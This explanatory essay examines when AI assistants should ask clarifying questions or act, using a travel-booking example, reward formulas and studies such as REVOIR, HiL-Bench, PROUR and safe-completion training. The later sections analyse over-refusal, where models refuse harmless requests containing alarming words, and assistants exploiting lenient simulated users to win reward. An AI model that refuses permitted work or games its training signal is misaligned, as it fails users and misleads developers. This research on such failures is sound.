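Doubling the weight of irreversible harm makes no difference here, because the wasted payment and the lost place are both permanent. It can make a difference if the traveller could recover from one of the mistakes. The table shows how sure the assistant would have to be before paying.

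| Situation | Equal weights | Irreversible harm counts double | Choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, and the place is lost for good | 67% | 67% | Pay under both |
| No refund, but the operator restores the place next morning for £200 | 75% | 86% | Pay with equal weights, otherwise wait |
| Refund available for a £20 fee, but the place is lost for good | 6% | 3% | Pay under both |

Equal weights already largely account for reversibility. A refund lowers the threshold from 67% to 6% without any extra weight, because a wrong payment then does little damage. Adding extra weight requires a reason that the calculation leaves out. One is the option value of learning something later. Another is that developers can notice and correct a misjudged loss if the action is reversible, but can't repair the damage if it isn't. It is also hard to say which losses deserve the extra weight, since the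 £200 fee in the middle row would be gone for good too.

Under the presumption for asking, the assistant should ring the traveller. Suppose the call has an even chance of waking them, and being woken is as bad for them as losing £20. The result depends mostly on what the assistant does if nobody answers. If it then pays, the traveller is on average £170 better off than if it had done nothing. If it treats silence as a no, they are only £110 better off, which is worse than if it had paid without ringing.

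The way software handles questions can settle this by accident. Willison (2026) describes a database agent that stops when it asks a question and resumes only when the user answers. That works well for deciding whether to save a query. But if a payment were due at midnight and the user were asleep, asking any question would amount to deciding not to pay. A presumption in favor of asking therefore needs a time limit and a default for when the user doesn't answer.

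These calculations don't apply if the traveller has told the assistant not to spend more than £100 without permission. OpenAI's rule then forbids the payment, and the rule seems right even though the traveller will probably lose something they wanted. Fraudsters often invent urgent deadlines, and people need to know what an assistant can do with their card while they sleep. If the assistant could exceed the limit whenever it was confident enough, the limit would not protect the traveller when that confidence was mistaken.

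Giving mistakes of action and inaction equal weight seems the best starting point for actions the traveller has authorised, with firm limits on everything else. But by eleven o'clock the assistant has already missed its best option, which was to ask the traveller earlier whether to pay. The deadline was in the booking from the start, so the assistant could have sent a message at six in the evening. If the interruption is as bad as losing £1 and the traveller replies, asking leaves them £239 better off on average than doing nothing, and the assistant has their permission to pay.

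## Training an assistant to act at the right time

Developers can try to teach a model when to ask questions by rewarding good decisions during training. They can also leave the model unchanged and have software work out, before each step, whether a question is worth asking. Either way, someone has to decide how bad a needless question is compared with a wrong action.

### What a reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a correct booking scores +1, a wrong one scores −L, and a question that always gets a true answer subtracts c. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)·L from acting and 1 − c from asking first. Acting scores higher when

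p > 1 − c / (1 + L)

The table shows how confident the model must be before acting beats asking.

| Price of a question (c) | Wrong act scores 0 | Wrong act scores −4 | Wrong act scores −19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 97.5% |

If asking questions carries no penalty, the model should ask whenever it is at all uncertain, even when a mistake would matter little. A developer who rewards only the final result and lets a simulated user answer unlimited questions will therefore train a model that asks constantly.

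Grading only the first reply has the opposite effect. Nobody answers the model's question, so asking counts as an unfinished task and scores 0. If a wrong act also scores 0, guessing is never worse than asking, and the model learns to guess even when it is 10% sure. If a wrong act scores −4, the model learns to act when it is more than 80% sure, although with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it should wait until it is 98% sure. Below 80%, it has no reason to prefer a question to a refusal, since both score 0. Developers can create this reward by accident when they have raters compare single replies and the raters prefer whichever looks finished.

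The formula also assumes that the user always answers correctly. If there are two options and the user's reply is right with probability r, the threshold falls to r − c / (1 + L). When replies are right 95% of the time and asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the score, the model should act if its confidence is above 85% when a wrong act scores 0, and above 93% when a wrong act scores −4. Training with simulated users who never make mistakes will therefore teach the model to ask too often.

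### Calculating before each move

Dong and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their method compares candidate questions while the assistant is working:

1. A language model lists possible user intentions or answers and gives each a probability.
2. It writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of replies, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each reply is, then estimates the probabilities again as if it had received that reply.
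4. The program uses these figures to calculate the question's value of information, then subtracts the price of asking.
5. If any question has a positive net value, the assistant asks the best one and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task. In the first, the assistant identified an animal from a list of 100. In the second, it chose among 15 diagnoses using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal identification. In the third, it predicted which of three flights a traveller would prefer after seeing five earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details removed.

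The method worked best on the flight task. GPT-4.1 scored 0.17 without asking any questions and 0.36 when it asked every traveller four. With the calculation, it also scored 0.36 but asked only 1.5 questions on average.

Two examples show why this training can work better than a confidence threshold. In an animal game, the assistant stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% sure. An assistant that waited for 90% confidence would have asked nine more. In a medical case, the assistant reached 90% confidence in irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but it kept asking because a mistake would be so serious. By the thirteenth question, it had correctly changed its diagnosis to constipation.

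Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task. That count is a little generous, because their tables show a few narrow losses as well as two clear ones, which came when asking questions carried a high penalty. The table gives combined scores for Gemini on the animal and medical games.

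| Price of a question | Calculated value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the best alternative was never to ask. An assistant with accurate estimates would have chosen this too, since it can always act at once, so this one must have overestimated how useful questions were. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. Such errors do little harm when the penalty is small, but when it is large, the method can't be relied on to stop asking at the right time.

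### Simulating the correction as well as the answer

REVOIR, the system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes a similar calculation for requests with no fixed list of meanings. In its question-answering version, a language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions and simulates how a user with each intention would reply. REVOIR also simulates acting first and having the user correct it. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value after subtracting the burden on the user.

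REVOIR was tested on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for other researchers' model, which was trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. The 44% comes from their paper rather than a new run.

The best version of REVOIR did better partly because it could read examples of other users' preferences before it started, which helped it guess what a new user might want. Without these examples, it satisfied about 50%, nearly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

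Another test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A simulated user had one version in mind and could correct a wrong answer. The table shows each method's best score, out of 1, with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Questions | Corrections | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, with no corrections | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
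| Let the model decide whether to ask | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Choose questions by information gain | 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.577 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Give the model the right answer to rephrase | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's answers were hardly better than those of a model left to decide for itself, but the user had to step in 3.6 times on average instead of 5.1. Few people would put up with even 3.6 exchanges to get the answer to a simple factual question, such as who played Santa.

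Giving a model more time to think did not reliably make it ask questions at better moments. When GPT-5.4 mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low, and its answers did not steadily improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

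When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by listing the actors from four versions of the film. Such direct answers scored higher than the interactive methods did with the same model, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. Like the bartenders who recited a short menu, an assistant may do better to cover every reading when that takes one paragraph, but it can't do this when the task is an action such as buying a train ticket.

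REVOIR's calculation also requires more computation. With the small model, it processed four to eight times as much text per request as the model that decided for itself. That is reasonable when an assistant is about to spend £600, but an assistant choosing a font should probably skip the calculation.

### Paying a model for good questions

Training could build good decisions into the model so that it makes them faster. Elfeki and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, a medium-sized open model, on tasks from HiL-Bench, each of which has several gaps that only a human can fill. The model gained a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward of up to 1, equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

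One version was trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and each was tested on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Both versions found more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on one kind of work also helped with the other, though less. The training reward did not include task completion, so the higher completion rate is good evidence that better questions helped.

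However, this reward would be a poor guide for an ordinary assistant. In a task with four gaps, a question about a new gap earns 0.55, counting its share of the final reward, and a useless question loses 0.1. The model therefore gains from asking any question with more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. At that threshold, it asks five or six useless questions for every useful one. This makes sense in HiL-Bench, where a single unfilled gap means failure, but so many useless questions would frustrate a traveller.

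Even within HiL-Bench, the reward can favour the wrong agent. An agent that finds all four gaps but also asks six irrelevant questions scores 1.6, while one that finds only three gaps but asks no irrelevant questions scores 1.65, even though it cannot complete the task. A reward for completing the task would correct this.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead rewards a question by how much more probable the model finds the user's true goal after the answer. The trainers have a written description of what the simulated user wants, and the reward is the increase in that description's log probability, averaged over its words. The reward is negative if the question makes the true goal look less likely, and 0 if the assistant asks nothing.

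They used this reward to train a small model that watches an agent handle customer requests and interrupts with questions. All the training requests came from a shop. The table shows the percentage of new shop requests and of airline requests on which one agent succeeded.

| How the questioner was trained | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioner | 16.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
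| No extra training | 16.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Another model rated its questions | 18.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Reward for identifying the goal | 18.3 | 17.3 | 1.3 |

Questions that another model rated highly improved results on the shop tasks but worsened them on the airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a difference of three percentage points is only one or two tasks. The trained questioner improved airline results for all five agents tested, which makes the result more convincing. Across both domains, the questioner raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

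This reward still measures how much information the model gains, not how useful it is. A delivery address is longer than "non-refundable", so learning it could earn the model a larger reward even if the address doesn't affect the purchase. The reward also includes no penalty for interrupting the user. Training still reduced the number of questions, apparently because irrelevant exchanges made the true goal harder for the model to predict.

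### Asking the user or checking the records

Li and colleagues' system, PROUR, includes their test for whether the agent should ask the user or check the records. It compares the agent's next action under five interpretations of the request, and lets the agent act when the comparison shows no need to ask or check.

The researchers also trained a small model to write PROUR's questions. The model is rewarded for making the user's goal easier to identify when PROUR asks the user, and for making the correct next action easier to identify when PROUR checks the records.

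With a fairly weak agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of shop and airline tasks on average, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method and 17.4% for the agent alone. Allowing only questions to the user lowered the average to 25.2%, and allowing only checks lowered it to 22.9%. Telling a language model to choose between asking, checking and acting gave 25.8%, so a developer can get much of the benefit with a prompt.

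Training the question writer made less difference as the agent improved. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The untrained writer is a larger model than the trained one, and both use PROUR's method for choosing where to look.

| Agent | No help | Untrained writer | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17.4 | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 |

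The advantage from training fell from about four percentage points to just over one. But choosing the right source of information still helped, since even the untrained writer raised DeepSeek's success rate by nearly ten points.

PROUR asks when disagreement between interpretations of a request passes a fixed level. Li and colleagues chose this level by how well it sorted 240 example steps into the right categories. The level doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so PROUR will treat an exchangeable fare and a non-refundable one the same way if the interpretations of the ticket request disagree equally in both cases. Making the level depend on the possible loss would be an easy improvement.

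### Telling the model its odds

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) examines whether models make poor choices because they can't weigh the options or because they don't know the probabilities. Qwen3 8B played a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could choose a box at once or check boxes first, but each check reduced the prize by a known fraction.

Adding the probability for each box to the prompt raised the share of games in which the model followed the researchers' reference policy from 23% to 94%, and raised its average reward from 0.476 to 0.625. The probabilities made almost no difference when the model could not reason before answering.

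The reference policy, as stated, is not always the best one. Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each check removes 40% of the prize. Choosing the most likely box immediately is worth 0.5 of the prize on average, while checking first is worth 0.48, but the policy would still check first. The increase in reward is therefore better evidence than the 94%.

In more realistic tasks, nobody knows the true odds, so Ding and colleagues estimated them. For factual questions, they asked the model how confident it was, then adjusted its stated confidence to match how often it had been right on other questions. This reduced the average error in its confidence from 62 percentage points to 3. The model could use the adjusted confidence to decide whether to answer from memory or search for a document first, which carried a penalty. Its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared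 with 0.226 for never searching and 0.213 for always searching.

The last task was to read a data file whose format the model could partly guess from the filename. The model could test a guess first or run its program and see whether it worked. A model trained on the reward alone always tested first, even when running the program carried a smaller penalty. A model that also received estimated odds changed its approach as the penalties changed. Its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.259, but a fixed approach could do much more harm where the penalties vary more widely.

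These experiments cover checking facts rather than asking people, and the same approach would be harder to use for preferences. A developer can measure how often a model is right about historical dates by marking its answers, but measuring how often it is right about which fare a traveller wants requires asking travellers, including those who never complain about a wrong ticket.

### Training against false refusals

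What a model learns to refuse depends on the mix of training examples. Suppose 90 of 100 training prompts that contain the word "kill" are harmful, and the model gains a point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. A model that can't tell them apart gains 90 points by refusing them all and 10 by answering them all. It will then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, even if nearly everyone who uses the word in practice is asking about software. Adding harmless training prompts with the same alarming words makes those words less useful for predicting harm, so the model has to learn what makes a request dangerous.

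*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed what the reward measures when it trained GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Safe-completion training judges the reply instead, multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score.

Suppose someone asks how a toxin damages cells. A full answer with laboratory instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal is safe but scores close to 0 for helpfulness, so its reward is also close to 0. A general explanation without the instructions might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. If the request is harmless and a full answer is safe, the full answer gets a reward of 1 and a refusal still gets close to 0.

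OpenAI reports that this training made models safer and more helpful than refusal training did. Safety improved most on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and the remaining failures were less severe. The approach works well for questions with a useful partial answer, but less well for all-or-nothing actions such as sending a payment. Its results also depend on the grader. If the grader penalizes harmless detail as dangerous, the model will learn to leave that detail out.

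### Practice with simulated users

Most of these methods rely on language models that play the user, and the assistant being trained can learn to exploit them. If a simulated user is too helpful, it may reveal the whole goal in reply to a vague question, and the assistant then earns a high reward without learning to ask specific questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* prevents this with a strict simulated user that gives information only in response to a specific, relevant question. But like the tests that rule out "Is there anything else I should know?", this gives the assistant no reason to ask open questions that real people might answer well.

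Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with people by having nine volunteers read finished conversations. The simulated user and the volunteers agreed on whether the last answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, and in most of these both accepted it. The volunteers rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Most of the other ten seemed fine but conflicted with the user's background information. A real person might not notice such a mistake, so an assistant that relies on corrections may receive fewer in practice.

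Nguyen-Hien et al. also ran tests with users who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." When a fifth of the replies were like this, REVOIR still gave the best or nearly the best answers. These replies wasted time but weren't misleading. The test did not include users who confidently give wrong information, such as a wrong date, which does more damage.

### The unmeasured price of a question

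The researchers themselves chose the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues mostly used 0.01 or 0.05 on a scale where a perfect purchase is worth 1, and assumed that the tenth question is no more annoying than the first. In the cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used 0.0005, because the methods they compared against did not account for the penalty. For factual questions, they did not penalize interrupting the user with a message below a word limit.

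If a correct act scores 1, a wrong act scores 0, and the user always answers correctly, an assistant with a penalty of 0.05 per question should act once it is more than 95% confident. With a penalty of 0.0005, it should keep asking until it is 99.95% confident. Researchers who use such different penalties can't both arrive at the right number of questions for the same user.

Training with the wrong penalty for asking can make a model ask too often or act too soon. Suppose a developer sets the penalty at 0.1, so the model acts when it is more than 90% sure. If the actual burden of an interruption on the traveller is 0.3, the model should act above 70%, but at 80% it still asks, which gives an expected value of 0.7 instead of 0.8. If the burden is only 0.02, the model should ask until it is 98% sure, but at 92% it already acts, which gives 0.92 instead of 0.98.

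Developers could estimate how much money avoiding a question is worth to people by giving them a choice. For example, they could offer travellers either a question before each booking or an automatic booking with a 5% chance of a £40 mistake. Someone indifferent to risk who prefers the automatic booking values avoiding the question at more than £2. Developers could also ask randomly chosen users a question and see how many abandon the task, though this would miss people who are annoyed but answer anyway.

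The penalty for gathering information will change during the day, since a question that is welcome at a desk may be dangerous on a motorway. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR can use a new penalty immediately. A trained model may need practice with many penalties, and even that may not be enough. Ding and colleagues varied the penalties and stated them in the prompt, but the model trained without estimated odds still learned a single routine.

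### Will the training carry over?

In the HiL-Bench experiment, training on database tasks helped with programming tasks, but both sets used the same tool for asking questions, and every request had several gaps. The model may have learned to recognise gaps in general, or it may partly have learned that this kind of test always contains some. Adding complete requests, with no gaps, would help to separate these explanations. It would also improve the training, because the model would lose points for every question it asked about a complete request.

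Developers should also repeat these experiments with current models. The reinforcement learning experiments trained models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and many of the agents those models helped failed most of their tasks even with good questions. A stronger agent can make better use of an answer, but it may already ask good questions without special training. PROUR's results suggest both, because as the agents improved, access to the right information remained valuable while the advantage from training a separate question writer nearly disappeared.
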